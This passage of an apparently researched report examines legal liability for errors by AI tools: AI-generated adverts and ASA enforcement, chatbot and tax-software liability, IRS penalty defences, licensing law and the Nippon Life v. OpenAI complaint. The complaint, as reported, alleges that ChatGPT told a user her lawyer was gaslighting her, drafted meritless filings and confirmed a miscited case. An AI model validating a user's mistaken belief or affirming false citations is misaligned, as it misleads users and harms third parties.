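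Once the magnesium variants are running, the system tests which one performs best. The false promise of better sleep probably attracts more buyers than free delivery does, so the system may show that variant more often. Drafting a contract creates no similar pressure to exaggerate.

Buyers are unlikely to catch the claim. Someone who sleeps badly after taking the capsules can't tell whether they would have slept worse without them, and few people will pursue a complaint over £14. A competitor knows the rules and can search the platforms' public advert libraries, but it might keep quiet if it makes similar claims itself. Trade associations sometimes complain on their members' behalf. For instance, the UK Vaping Industry Association challenged Golden Vape's eBay adverts, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *ASA Adjudication on Golden Vape UK Ltd*.

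The ASA might find the advert without a complaint. Its monitoring has already led it to investigate supplement sellers, including Evolution Slimming and Myota, but it was looking for weight-loss claims, and a search for those would probably miss a claim about sleep.

### How much the regulator's monitoring catches

The ASA's system collects adverts from social media, search engines and other websites. AI models pick out the adverts on a chosen topic and flag possible breaches, and ASA staff decide whether to act, as the ASA explains in *Active Ad Monitoring system*. The system processed 28 million adverts in 2024 and 59.6 million in 2025, according to the ASA's *2025 objectives and KPIs*.

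The number of adverts that businesses changed or removed after the ASA's work fell over the same period, from 33,903 in 2024 to 22,383 in 2025. The monitoring system found 94% of those changed or removed in 2024. The 2024 figures come from Decision Marketing's *ASA AI tool kept tabs on 28m online ads in 12 months*, and the 2025 figure comes from the *ASA & CAP Annual Report 2025*, which the ASA publishes with the committees that write the advertising code.

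This doesn't show that adverts became more accurate, because the total depends heavily on which topics the ASA pursues. In the first half of 2025, only 197 of the adverts changed or withdrawn were for anything other than prescription-only medicines, according to the ASA and CAP's *Mid-year report 2025*. Only 16% were paid adverts, the kind that Meta's and Google's tools produce, and the rest were unpaid, such as claims on a company's own website.

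The ASA also resolved more than 40,000 complaints, nearly all from the public, about 25,397 adverts in 2025. The Media Leader's *ASA’s AI monitoring system processed twice as many ads last year* reports that monitoring led to 68 formal rulings, 23% of the year's total. The ASA says complaints about AI-generated adverts are growing but doesn't say how many it receives.

A study of alcohol adverts comes closest to measuring how common errors are. The ASA collected nearly 6,000 paid adverts from early 2025, and 96% appeared to follow the alcohol rules. Among the adverts for alcohol-free drinks that it assessed, 48% raised possible problems, often because they didn't clearly state the drink's strength. The ASA didn't separate adverts made with AI from the rest, so the study can't show whether automation makes errors more likely.

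### Who answers for the tool's mistake

Advertisers in the UK remain responsible even when a campaign is entirely automated, as Lewis Silkin's *New guidance for AI generated ads* (2023) explains. The ASA has applied this rule in several cases, and it ruled against all five businesses in the table. The table draws on the ASA's rulings and on summaries by the lawyer Brinsley Dresden, in *After The ASA Upholds Complaints Against Nike, Lacoste And Superdry* (2025), and the law firm Gordons, in *ASA Ruling in Crackdown on Availability of Advertised Hotel Prices* (2025) and *ASA Upholds Complaint Against Hotel Booking Site* (2025).

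| Business | Problem with the advert | Google's part, usually by the business's account | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripe & Stare | Sexualised image of a model | Chose the image from the company's website | A member of the public |
| Phlo | Promoted prescription-only medicines | Wrote the headline | ASA monitoring |
| Hilton | "From" prices it couldn't support | Pricing tool malfunctioned | ASA monitoring |
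| Booking.com | Misleading "from" price | Chose the dates and price | ASA monitoring |
| Superdry | Unsupported claim of "sustainable style" | Chose the web page each customer reached | ASA monitoring |

These look like honest errors or poor judgment. Superdry had evidence that 64% of the garments, footwear and accessories it bought contained sustainably sourced material, according to the ASA's *Supergroup Internet Ltd* (2025). But the ASA thought shoppers would take "sustainable" to mean that none of its products harmed the environment at any stage, which Superdry couldn't prove. An AI tool can easily create this kind of problem by shortening "made with 64% recycled cotton" to "sustainable", because the company's evidence supports only the original wording.

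After a ruling on an advert for a toy dog, the law firm Wiggin warned that a notice about AI-generated content can't correct a misleading overall impression.

Sellers can even be responsible for adverts they have never seen. In 2024 a website called Shoparade ran a Google advert for a vape that Golden Vape had listed on eBay. Golden Vape hadn't approved the advert and had no relationship with Shoparade, but eBay requires sellers to let third parties advertise their listings. In *Golden Vape UK Ltd* (2025), the ASA accepted that Golden Vape had been unaware of the advert but still held it responsible. It also told Shoparade to follow the rules. The ASA can't fine anyone, so the usual consequence is an order to stop and bad publicity.

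Meta's contract also puts the risk on the advertiser. From 30 October 2026, advertisers are "solely responsible" for what its AI features create or change, including features that Meta switches on itself, according to Rijo's *Meta makes advertisers solely responsible for its AI ad edits* (2026). Under the earlier wording, they were responsible for the output of tools they chose to use. Rijo relies on a reading of the new terms by the trade magazine Adweek and couldn't check every quotation. A business accepts the terms by continuing to advertise. Meta's liability to an advertiser was already capped at the greater of $100 or the fees paid over the previous year.

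The magnesium seller must therefore hold proof of a claim before it runs, even though Meta's system may write the claim after she has gathered her proof. Her only reliable protection is to approve every variant or turn the feature off. Meta could block unapproved health claims for every supplement seller at once, probably at far lower cost than sellers checking their own adverts, but it has little financial reason to under the new terms.

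### Deliberate fraud

An honest seller will usually remove a false claim once told about it, but a fraudster wants the claim to run. One seller used AI-generated pictures of an invented bootmaker called Henry to sell supposedly handmade boots and never replied to the ASA's questions, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke.

*Meta is earning a fortune on a deluge of fraudulent ads* (Reuters, 2025) cites internal documents in which Meta estimated in late 2024 that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from adverts for scams and banned goods. A Meta spokesman called the estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" and said the true figure was lower, but declined to give it.

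The documents show that Meta banned an advertiser only if its systems calculated at least a 95% chance of fraud. Likely scammers below that threshold had to pay more to win auctions for advertising space. Meta says the higher prices reduced scam reports and slightly reduced its revenue. But the policy still let Meta sell space to advertisers it believed were probably dishonest.

According to one document, the team vetting suspicious advertisers couldn't take action that cost Meta more than 0.15% of revenue, about $135 million in the first half of 2025. According to another, Meta earned $3.5 billion every six months from the scam adverts with the highest legal risk, so $135 million is roughly 4% of that income. Meta denies that the 0.15% was a hard limit. It also says it removed more than 134 million pieces of scam advertising in 2025, up to early November, but calculating a catch rate would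 also require the number that stayed up.

These figures are a poor guide to honest mistakes, because a filter that looks for suspicious advertisers is unlikely to stop an established magnesium seller. But they do show that a platform may tolerate bad adverts when removing them costs money.

Using an agency doesn't guarantee honest adverts either. Fortune (2025), citing Reuters, reported that Meta reinstated 4,000 suspended Chinese agencies in late 2024, and that about half of the $240 million a year they brought in was tied to adverts that broke Meta's safety policies. An agency can protect the public by checking claims, but it can also help fraudsters get past the platform's defences by selling them access.

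### When the platform's AI wrote the claim

In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects websites from liability for content that others provide. Courts have applied it to scam adverts for years, as Goldman notes in *Ninth Circuit Does More Damage to Section 230*. The protection is weaker if the website helped create the content.

In March 2026 a federal judge in California let claims against Meta for negligence, unjust enrichment and aiding fraud proceed in *Bouck v. Meta*. The plaintiffs said scammers had used Meta's AI to generate text and images for fraudulent adverts. Under the test the judge applied, a website loses its Section 230 protection if it "contributes materially" to what makes the content unlawful, and the judge decided that the alleged help met that test (Tushnet, 2026, *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court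 says*).

The magnesium advert would arguably be a stronger case against Meta than *Bouck* if the seller were American, because she approved a lawful text and Meta's system added the unlawful claim, whereas the scammers in *Bouck* wanted a fraudulent advert. But if the seller had written the line about sleep herself and Meta had only published it, Section 230 would probably still protect Meta. Another California judge dismissed a suit over scam adverts that same month because the plaintiffs hadn't alleged that Meta co-created them, as Eslinger reports in *Meta Gets Class Suit Over Scam Investment Ads Axed, For Now* (2026).

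*Bouck* is a limited precedent. The judge had to assume the plaintiffs' allegations were true, and other courts don't have to follow the ruling, according to Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026). The plaintiffs also lost, according to Goldman's *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026). Losing immunity removes only one of Meta's defences, and a plaintiff still has to prove Meta acted unlawfully. Even if a buyer won, the advertiser might end up paying, because Meta's terms require advertisers to indemnify it against third-party claims.

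## Liability: who pays for an error nobody caught

When every checker misses an error, the loss falls on whoever the error harms, such as the heirs under an invalid will or a taxpayer who overpaid. Liability law can shift that loss only after somebody discovers the error. The injured person then needs a claim that a court will accept and a defendant who can pay. Clients of lawyers and accountants often have both, while customers of a direct service usually have neither. In a tax case, those customers may also owe a penalty that an accountant's client would avoid.

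### What a client must prove

To win a malpractice claim, a client must show four things: the professional owed them a duty of care, the professional breached it by working below the standard of a reasonably competent member of the profession, the client suffered a loss that the court can measure, and the breach caused that loss.

Suppose a lawyer misses the deadline for suing over a $20,000 debt. The client can easily prove the first two elements, but causation is harder. The client has to show that they would have won the original case, so the malpractice trial has to decide that case too. In most US states, a client who had only a 40% chance of winning recovers nothing, because they would probably have lost anyway. An English court could award them 40% of the claim. The client also has to show that the debtor could have paid.

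If the lawyer is insured, there is money to collect. A signature on the work makes it clear who the client can sue. Discipline by a state bar doesn't compensate anyone.

### The same claim against a software company

A lawyer owes a client a duty of care because the client hired them as a lawyer. Direct services write their contracts to avoid that relationship. Under LegalZoom's *Terms of Use*, updated in April 2026, the company checks customers' answers for completeness, spelling and consistency, but not for legal sufficiency. Customers also agree that they are representing themselves.

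Intuit's *Terms Of Service For TurboTax Online Tax* (2026) state that Intuit is not in the business of giving tax or legal advice unless it specifically discloses otherwise. The company warns that its AI assistants may produce output that is inaccurate or wrong for the customer's situation, and it makes customers "solely responsible" for the results of using them.

A company can be liable for what its chatbot tells a customer. Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. It told him he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the discount within 90 days, but the airline had no such policy. When Air Canada refused to pay, it argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, according to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026). In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument, found that the airline had negligently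 misled Moffatt and awarded him about C$650 in damages.

*Moffatt* was a decision on the merits, but it came from a small-claims tribunal whose decisions don't bind courts. Air Canada was also describing its own fares, which it was in the best position to know. The case is therefore more like one in which a tax company's chatbot misstates the company's refund policy than one in which a general chatbot misstates tenancy law. The case also didn't test how well a disclaimer works, because Air Canada never gave the tribunal the contract terms it wanted to rely on.

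Disclaimers helped OpenAI win *Walters v. OpenAI*, which a Georgia court decided in May 2025. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. The judge ruled for OpenAI without a trial, partly because ChatGPT's warnings meant a reasonable reader would not have taken the output as fact. She also found that Walters hadn't shown that OpenAI was careless, given its efforts to reduce errors.

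That ruling was also on the merits, but it was in a defamation case, and the journalist soon worked out that the accusation was false. A tenant who lost her home after relying on a wrong deadline would have a more sympathetic claim. She would still need to show what a careful company would have done differently, because an error alone doesn't prove negligence.

The law has no settled standard for how often a carefully made tool may be wrong. In some tax tests, the best models get about two-thirds of returns fully right, and no court has decided whether selling a tool like that to the public is negligent. Negligence should be easier to prove when an error repeats. If a tax program gets the refund line wrong for every customer due a refund, a simple test before release would have revealed the error.

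Chatbot users have one advantage, since they may still have a transcript of the tool's exact answers, whereas a client and a lawyer may remember a phone call differently. But if the transcript shows that the user left out an important fact or ignored a warning, the company can use it to argue that the user caused the loss.

### Why the contract usually decides who pays

Even a customer who can prove all four elements may recover very little. LegalZoom limits its liability to the price the customer paid and excludes consequential damages, meaning losses that follow from the error. If an error in a $100 will costs the heirs $50,000, the cap would limit their recovery to $100.

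LegalZoom also requires individual arbitration, unless the customer takes the dispute to small claims court or opts out by certified mail within 30 days of accepting the terms. The agreement is written to cover people named in a customer's estate documents. A court might not enforce it against an heir who never agreed to it, but the heir would have to argue that point before the dispute over the will could be heard.

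The customer might try to avoid the contract's liability cap by suing for negligence, but in most US states the economic loss rule limits negligence claims for purely financial loss. A homeowner can sue the manufacturer for negligence if a faulty heater burns down the house. But if faulty software costs a customer $9,000 without injuring anyone or damaging property, a court will often allow only a contract claim, which is subject to the cap.

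Lawyers and accountants are an exception to the rule, because clients hire them to protect their finances. Many states also allow claims against businesses that carelessly supply false information for others to rely on. A customer of a tax or legal tool would probably bring such a claim, and the provider would answer that it had warned the customer in its terms not to rely on the information.

Hybrid services are safer for customers when a lawyer does the work. LegalZoom disclaims any attorney-client relationship with its customers, but they can form one with the outside attorneys it introduces. It calls a law firm in its plans "experienced" only if the lead partner has at least five years in practice, malpractice insurance and no public discipline in the past five years. A customer could sue that firm for bad advice in the ordinary way, but someone who only filled in the form could not.

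### Whether a chatbot's answer is a product

Strict product liability would remove one of these obstacles, because the injured person would have to prove that the product was defective but not that the company was careless. It would apply only if the chatbot's answer counts as a product.

The leading case against strict liability for published information is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). Two people picked and ate wild mushrooms after consulting *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, and both needed liver transplants. A US federal appeals court held that the printed book was a product but the ideas in it were not, so strict liability did not apply. It also held that the publisher had no duty to check the book's accuracy.

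The court distinguished the mushroom book from aeronautical charts, which earlier courts had treated as products because pilots use them much like a compass. It suggested that software might also be a product if it fails to produce the result it was designed for. On that reasoning, a tax engine that adds up income wrongly seems closer to a product, while a chatbot's explanation of tenancy law seems closer to the book. A chatbot that drafts a lease falls somewhere in between.

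In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims go ahead in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, brought by a mother whose 14-year-old son died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in the conversations. The ruling was only procedural and assumed that the mother's allegations were true, and the companies agreed to settle in January 2026. The March 2026 ruling against Meta over AI-generated scam adverts was procedural too. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) still lists the distinction between products and services as a way for defendants to get a case dismissed.

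Winning this argument wouldn't be enough to recover money for most legal and tax errors. Product liability mainly compensates people for injuries and damaged property, not for purely financial losses such as an excessive tax bill.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive has the same gap. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and counts software, including AI, as a product. Companies can't exclude this liability by contract. But the directive covers only death, injury, property damage and the loss of data that isn't used professionally, not purely financial loss. According to its recitals, information is also not a product. A software maker could therefore be liable if its program wipes a family's photographs, but probably not if the program wipes a firm's books or advises a family to claim the wrong tax relief.

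A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, might have done more for these customers. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 to make negligence claims under national law easier to prove. In some cases, courts would have presumed that a company's fault caused the AI's harmful output. National law would still have decided which losses count, so customers would have benefited most in countries that compensate purely financial loss more readily, such as France. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it saw no prospect of agreement and would withdraw the proposal, which it later did.

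### How US tax penalties work

A US taxpayer who underpays through negligence owes the missing tax, interest and a penalty of 20% of the underpayment. The same penalty applies to a substantial understatement, which for an individual means one that exceeds both $5,000 and 10% of the correct tax. The woman whose software misread her wages, leaving her $648 short, would be far below that threshold, but she would owe a penalty of about $130 if the IRS considered her negligent.

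Taxpayers can avoid the penalty by showing that they had reasonable cause for the error and acted in good faith. Under the Internal Revenue Service's regulation *§ 1.6664–4* (2014), the effort they made to work out the right tax generally matters most. An honest misunderstanding can qualify if it was reasonable for someone with the taxpayer's education and experience. An isolated mistake in copying or arithmetic can also qualify.

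Another route is to show reliance on a professional. The Tax Court set out a three-part test in the *Neonatology* case, which the U.S. Tax Court's *Mills v. Commissioner* (2013) quotes:

1. The adviser was a competent professional with enough expertise to justify the reliance.
2. The taxpayer gave the adviser the necessary and accurate information.
3. The taxpayer actually relied in good faith on the adviser's judgment.

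The defence can protect people from an expert's mistake. The Tax Adviser reports a case in which a woman left the proceeds of a stock sale off her return, and the court excused her because she had followed a tax professional's advice. In February 2026 the court excused a couple named George from disputed penalties because they had relied on alliantgroup, a large adviser on research tax credits, according to Federal Tax Procedure (2026).

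Hiring a professional doesn't always protect a taxpayer from penalties. In *Woodsum*, a return left out income from a complex investment. The Journal of Accountancy explains that the taxpayers could not use the defence of relying on professional advice, because the income was left out by mistake and nobody had advised them to omit it. The court also upheld penalties in *Ataya* (2025), where the taxpayers had left out dividends. *Tax Court Sustains Accuracy-Related Penalties*, from Current Federal Tax Developments, reports that the court rejected their claim of relying on a professional.

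A client may struggle to show that an untrained preparer was competent, as the first part of the test requires, while accountants and lawyers usually qualify. The court has set no exact threshold for competence and often asks whether the adviser's credentials made them appear qualified, according to Freeman Law's *IRS Tax Penalties and the Tax Professional Reliance Defense*.

### Taxpayers who blamed their software

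No published Tax Court decision appears to have settled whether relying on a chatbot's tax advice can be reasonable cause. The closest guide is the court's decisions on taxpayers who blamed tax software, most of whom lost.

In *Michael G. Bunney v. Commissioner* (2000), the U.S. Tax Court wrote that tax software "is only as good as the information one inputs into it," a sentence that later judges quote. Bunney had left out a $64,054 gain on his house and deducted $11,000 for buying a horse. He argued that the tax form was complicated and that he had used tax software. The court upheld the penalty on those items but lifted it on half of his retirement withdrawals, because the law on them had been unsettled.

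In *Langley v. Commissioner* (2013), the U.S. Tax Court upheld a $1,193 penalty against a couple who relied entirely on TurboTax and admitted doing no other research. They had claimed rental losses on a house where the wife's mother lived, while reporting no rent, and had listed their married daughter as a dependant. The court thought TurboTax was unlikely to have caused the errors.

Even a real software error may not protect a taxpayer from a penalty. According to Procedurally Taxing's *Honest Mistakes Happen But a Two Million Dollar Difference in Mortgage Interest*, the Busches entered mortgage interest of $21,201.25, but their program dropped the decimal point and recorded $2,120,125. They still lost their penalty defense because they had not properly reviewed the return, as the headline of Tax Notes' *Failure to Review Return Undermines Couple’s Penalty Defense* indicates. Under *Jacobson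 v. Comm'r*, relying on a preparer or a program is unreasonable if even a quick look at the return would show the mistake.

In *Olsen v. Commissioner* (2011), the U.S. Tax Court excused Kurt Olsen from a $1,859 penalty for an error he made using tax software, though he still owed $9,297 in tax. His wife had received interest from her mother's estate, which was reported on a form the couple had never seen before. The judge accepted that Olsen had bought a more sophisticated version of his software to handle the form, made one entry error and checked the return with the program's review tools before filing.

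The decision isn't precedent, and *You're Only as Good as Your Tax Software* (Marr) argues that it was wrong. *The TurboTax Defense* (Mock and Shurtz, 2014) criticises the courts for never clarifying when blaming software is justified, and calls for the Treasury to write rules on the question.

A newer ruling leaves some room for blaming a software malfunction. In *Dealers Auto Auction* (2025), the court rejected the IRS's "blanket assertion" that a software failure can never be reasonable cause, according to Gray Reed's *Tax Court Ruling Could Impact AI Software Tax Reporting* (2025). The business, which had failed to file reports of large cash payments, still lost because it never showed that its employees had entered the information correctly, as Journal of Accountancy's *LLC lacks reasonable cause for information reporting failures* explains.

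### How a chatbot user might defend the penalty

Someone who followed a chatbot's advice would have trouble meeting the professional-reliance test. A chatbot has no credentials, and its provider usually tells users not to treat its answers as professional advice. The regulation also defines advice as the analysis or conclusion "of a person". US tax law counts companies as persons, so a taxpayer could argue that the answer was the company's own conclusion, though the provider's disclaimers weaken that argument. The argument is stronger for tax companies' assistants, because accountants and tax law experts review the material behind them, as the Taxpayer Advocate Service (2024) notes.

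In one of the regulation's examples, a man asks a friend with no tax training how to pay less tax, follows the suggestion without further inquiry and claims the benefits. He does not have reasonable cause. Someone who asks a chatbot and files whatever it produces seems to be in much the same position.

The user might do better with the general defence, which doesn't require a professional. Someone who gave the chatbot all the relevant documents, checked its answer against IRS guidance and read the finished return could argue that they made the same kind of effort as Olsen, and a saved conversation might prove it. A user whose agent prepares and files the return after one click would have much less evidence of effort.

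The type of error also matters. If a chatbot misreads one digit, the mistake resembles Olsen's isolated copying error, though the IRS could reply that comparing the return with the wage form would have exposed it. Inventing a deduction is a mistake of law. The user's ignorance of the law might make that mistake understandable, but a court could still ask why they didn't check. Gray Reed also asks whether a client can rely on an accountant who relied on AI, a question the court has not yet answered.

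So far, Tax Court cases that mention AI mostly concern invented citations in court papers. Journal of Accountancy's *A recipe for sanctions* discusses one such case, *Clinco*. In Bloomberg Government's *Don’t Trust AI, Always Verify. Tax Law Still Needs Humans* (2026), a tax practitioner says that one taxpayer received an avoidable penalty because counsel relied on a tax rule that AI had made up. The article doesn't name the case, so it is weak evidence of how courts will treat ordinary taxpayers.

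### One $9,000 error and four taxpayers

Suppose four people each underpay their taxes by $9,000, and each owes $1,000 in interest by the time the IRS finds the error. The first gave an accountant all the facts and followed the accountant's wrong advice about a deduction. The second entered everything correctly, but TurboTax made a calculation error. The third used TurboTax and claimed a deduction they weren't entitled to. The fourth claimed the same deduction because a chatbot said they could. Assume the IRS doesn't excuse the last two for trying to get their taxes right.

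| Taxpayer | Tax | Penalty | Interest | Likely cost to the taxpayer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountant's client | $9,000 | Probably waived | $1,000, perhaps recoverable from the accountant | $9,000 to $10,000 |
| Software buyer, calculation error | $9,000 | $1,800, paid under the guarantee | $1,000, paid under the guarantee | $9,000 |
| Software buyer, wrong deduction | $9,000 | $1,800 | $1,000 | $11,800 |
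| Chatbot user | $9,000 | $1,800 | $1,000 | $11,800 |

All four owe the tax, because they would have owed it if nobody had made a mistake. For the same reason, a client who sues an accountant can generally recover penalties and the cost of fixing the return, but not the tax itself. States differ on whether the client can also recover interest.

The second taxpayer does best because Intuit's accuracy guarantee covers penalties and interest caused by a TurboTax calculation error. According to Intuit, customers must claim within 30 days of the first penalty notice, and the payment covers only the amounts on that notice. The guarantee doesn't cover mistakes in the customer's own entries, so the third taxpayer gets nothing from it.

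A hybrid service's guarantee doesn't necessarily cover legal judgment. TaxAct's *Expert Accuracy Guarantee* covers penalties and interest from its expert's calculation error, but the taxpayer still owes any extra tax. A customer whose expert misunderstood the law might have to rely on the *Neonatology* defence instead.

The difference between the best and worst outcomes in the table is $2,800. If a taxpayer had a one-in-20 chance of making such an error and the IRS always found it, protection against the penalty and interest would be worth about $140 a year, which is less than many accountants charge. An accountant's main financial value is therefore in finding deductions and preventing errors, rather than in being liable for them.

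For errors that make a customer overpay tax, Intuit promises to refund only the price of the software, and only if another tax preparation method gives the customer a larger refund. A customer who missed a $2,000 tax credit would get back the price of the software and have to amend the return to get the $2,000.

### Bills that would make chatbot companies pay

A New Jersey bill, A5607, would subject chatbots to product liability claims. Legislators introduced it on 5 October 2026, and on 19 October an Assembly committee approved it and sent it to the Appropriations Committee, according to *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products*, by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC). It was not law as of early November. EPIC is a campaign group that helped write the model for the bill. EPIC's *People-First Chatbot Bill* (2026) sets out liability standards for "injuries caused by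 the use of chatbots".

New Jersey bill A5607 may do little for people with faulty contracts or tax returns. The state's product liability law defines harm as physical injury, emotional harm, damage to property other than the product itself, and similar losses. Unless A5607 widens that definition, a customer who lost only money would still have no product liability claim.

A similar bill in the Illinois General Assembly, *HB5044*, would make a chatbot provider liable for any injury its chatbot causes, even if the provider took all reasonable care. The House sent it back to the Rules Committee in March 2026, and supporters and opponents were still arguing over it in May. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* describes a bipartisan bill in Congress, the AI LEAD Act, that would also treat AI as a product.

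New York's S5668 is better suited to financial errors. It would impose liability for wrong or misleading chatbot information that causes "financial loss or other demonstrable harm" (BillTrack50, *NY S05668*, 2025). The bill was in committee in January 2026. *NY Bill Would Expand Liability For Chatbot Operators* (Keckley, 2026) describes a New York Senate bill aimed at chatbots that give advice reserved for licensed professionals such as lawyers.

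### Whether liability would bring more checking or less help

EPIC (2026) argues that strict liability would make technology companies accountable to people their products have harmed. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, objects in its *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois HB5044, the Chatbot Liability Act* (2026) that AI systems are not products and that fraud and negligence law already deals with bad actors. The second objection is weak for legal and tax errors because the economic loss rule and the providers' own terms block many negligence claims.

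Its warning about innovation deserves more weight. In the earlier example, one in 100 of the drafting tool's leases contains a $10,000 error, an average loss of $100 per lease. Suppose a $2 automatic test would catch 80% of those errors. A provider that had to pay for the rest would pay an average of $20 per lease for errors, plus $2 for the test. If it raised its price by $22 to cover this, tenants would still be $78 better off on average, before any legal costs.

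The result is worse when the provider can't find the error. If the lease is wrong because the tenant never mentioned a pet or a lodger, no test of the draft will reveal the mistake. Making the provider pay would raise the price of each lease by up to $100 without preventing any errors. Under malpractice law and the *Neonatology* test, professionals already aren't normally liable for errors caused by facts their clients withheld. A liability rule for software could make the same exception while still requiring the software to ask obvious questions.

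A free chatbot has no price to raise, so its provider might refuse to answer legal and tax questions. That would protect some people from bad advice, but it would also hurt people who can't afford a lawyer. In the earlier example, cheap drafting let a person with a $3,000 claim gain an average of $400 by suing alone, and a refusal would eliminate that gain. Wealthier customers would lose less because they could hire a professional.

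North Carolina offers some evidence that liability doesn't have to drive providers away. Since 2016 the state has let websites sell fill-in legal documents if, among other conditions, a local lawyer reviews each blank form and the seller doesn't disclaim liability. LegalZoom still serves the state, and its terms exempt North Carolina consumers from the warranty disclaimer and the cap on damages. But LegalZoom can pay a lawyer once to review a form that thousands of people will use. A chatbot writes a new answer each time, so its provider would have to test the system and accept that some wrong answers will still reach customers.

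## Licensing law and regulators' trials of services without lawyers

Licensing rules are meant to prevent errors by restricting who may give legal help, whereas liability rules compensate people after an error. Most US states forbid unlicensed people to practise law, yet generally let anyone sell a book of blank legal forms. Software falls somewhere between the two, and courts have argued for decades about which it more closely resembles.

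### From blank forms to software that makes choices

In the 1990s Parsons Technology sold Quicken Family Lawyer, a program with more than 100 legal forms. Its packaging promised to interview users and tailor documents to their situation, according to CaseBriefsCo's *Unauthorized Practice Of Law Committee v. Parsons Technology, Inc*. A disclaimer appeared the first time a user ran the program, and after that only in a help menu. A Texas committee that enforces the licensing law sued, and in 1999 a federal judge banned the program from sale in the state. According to Casebriefs' summary of the ruling, Texas law counted any service requiring legal skill as the practice of law, and even advising someone whether to file a form requires such skill.

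Texas legislators then changed the definition of practicing law to exclude software that clearly states it is no substitute for a lawyer's advice, and the Fifth Circuit lifted the ban in June 1999 in *The Unauthorized Practice of Law Committee v. Parsons Technology Inc*. The exemption depends on that statement, regardless of the quality of the documents the software produces. A chatbot maker could plausibly claim it too.

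A bankruptcy program did worse in California. Jayson Reynoso paid $219 for 60 days' use of a website advertised as an expert system that "knows the law". He typed in his debts and property, and the software filled in the official forms and chose his exemptions, the provisions that let a bankrupt person keep some property. Reynoso then filed the forms himself. At the first meeting with his creditors, the trustee (the official who administers a bankruptcy) noticed errors in the forms and asked how he had prepared them.

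Judge Betty Fletcher (2007) held in *In re Reynoso* that the website's owner had practised law without a licence. She relied on the combination of the site's advertised legal expertise and its software, which went well beyond typing by deciding where each fact belonged, picking the exemptions and supplying the legal citations. The lower court had already found the service practically worthless and ordered the owner to repay customers in the district.

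In the third case, *Janson et al v. LegalZoom.com, Inc* (2011), nobody said the documents were wrong. Todd Janson had bought a will from LegalZoom for $121.95, and two other Missouri customers had paid $249 to set up a company. Judge Nanette Laughrey could follow either of two lines of Missouri decisions. One allowed the sale of do-it-yourself divorce kits, provided the seller gave no personal advice. The other stopped businesses from charging a separate fee to prepare legal documents from facts that customers supplied.

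She put LegalZoom in the second group. Its software turned a customer's answers into a finished document, and LegalZoom's employees had programmed the software and reviewed the results (Hadfield 2011, *Gillian Hadfield on Evidence-based Regulation for Law*). Adams Drafting's *LegalZoom and the Slippery Slope of Unauthorized-Practice-of-Law Analysis* calls the court's distinction between a printed kit and an online form unpersuasive. LegalZoom settled soon after the ruling, so no higher court reviewed it.

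Under Missouri's penalty, customers could sue for three times the fee, whether or not the service had harmed them. For Janson's will, that came to about $366, even if the will would have disinherited his family.

These rulings also discourage checking. LegalZoom's staff read each customer's answers for spelling and inconsistent names, but the company threatened to dismiss anyone who gave legal advice. A Florida decision that the Missouri courts followed had let a typist sell divorce forms but barred her from correcting customers' "errors and omissions". An employee who noticed that a customer had chosen the wrong kind of will was safer saying nothing. Under the rule, customers must go to a lawyer to have such errors corrected, but a customer who doesn't know there is an error has no reason to go.

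### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

The first prominent test of licensing law for chatbots began with a client who had a lawyer. Nearly everything known about the case comes from the complaint that Nippon Life (2026) filed against OpenAI in a federal court in Illinois on 4 March, so what follows is the insurer's allegation except where a court has ruled.

Graciela Dela Torre had disability insurance with Nippon through her employer. The insurer stopped paying in 2021, she sued, and they settled in January 2024. Nippon paid her, she gave up all claims over the policy, and the court dismissed the case with prejudice, meaning she could not bring it again.

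A year later she told her lawyer, Kevin Probst, that she thought the settlement contained errors and that she wanted to challenge it. Probst replied on 7 January 2025 that there were no such errors, that she had signed a release, and that the case could not be reopened. She uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her. ChatGPT responded that he was, and that his letter dismissed her perspective and was meant to manipulate her emotionally. She then fired her lawyers.

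*ChatGPT on trial* (Curtis-Ives, 2026), a lawyer's commentary on the complaint, calls Probst's advice correct, and the court's later ruling supports that. The lawyer had therefore stopped the mistake before it reached a court, and he lost the client over it. Dela Torre asked about the tone of his letter. A lawyer can be brusque and still be right, so an answer about his manner didn't help her judge whether she could reopen the case.

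ChatGPT then drafted a motion to reopen it, which she filed herself. The motion relied on Rule 60(b), a federal rule that lets a court undo a final judgment in a few situations. It argued, among other things, that her own former lawyers had pressured her into signing a blank signature page, but the part of the rule it cited covers misconduct by the opposing party. Anyone who looked up the rule would have found that it exists, but might still have missed that the cited part didn't apply to her own lawyers.

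The court denied the motion on 13 February 2025, about three weeks after she entered the case without a lawyer. The court wrote that her "second thoughts are not a valid reason to reopen this lawsuit". The ruling corrected the legal error, but Nippon's expenses continued. She had filed 21 other motions, a subpoena and eight notices in the closed case. In March she added Nippon to a new lawsuit against two other companies, where she filed another 44 motions and similar requests. Nippon says ChatGPT drafted or helped draft all of them, and that responding cost it about $300,000.

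One filing cited a 2013 decision called *Carr v. Gateway*, supposedly on arbitration. Nippon's lawyers looked up the reference and found a case about overtime pay. When they asked ChatGPT whether it knew the decision, it answered yes and gave a summary, so a user who checked the citation with the same tool would have been reassured. The Illinois Supreme Court did decide an arbitration case named *Carr v. Gateway* in 2011, so a quick search for the name might also have seemed to confirm the citation.

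Nippon makes three claims:

- **Interference with a contract.** OpenAI knew of the settlement, because Dela Torre had described it to ChatGPT, and intentionally induced her to break it.
- **Abuse of process.** Dela Torre used court filings to harass Nippon, and OpenAI helped her.
- **Unlicensed practice of law.** ChatGPT gave her legal advice and drafted court papers without a licence.

It wants $300,000 in compensation, $10 million in punitive damages and an order that would stop OpenAI from practising law in Illinois.

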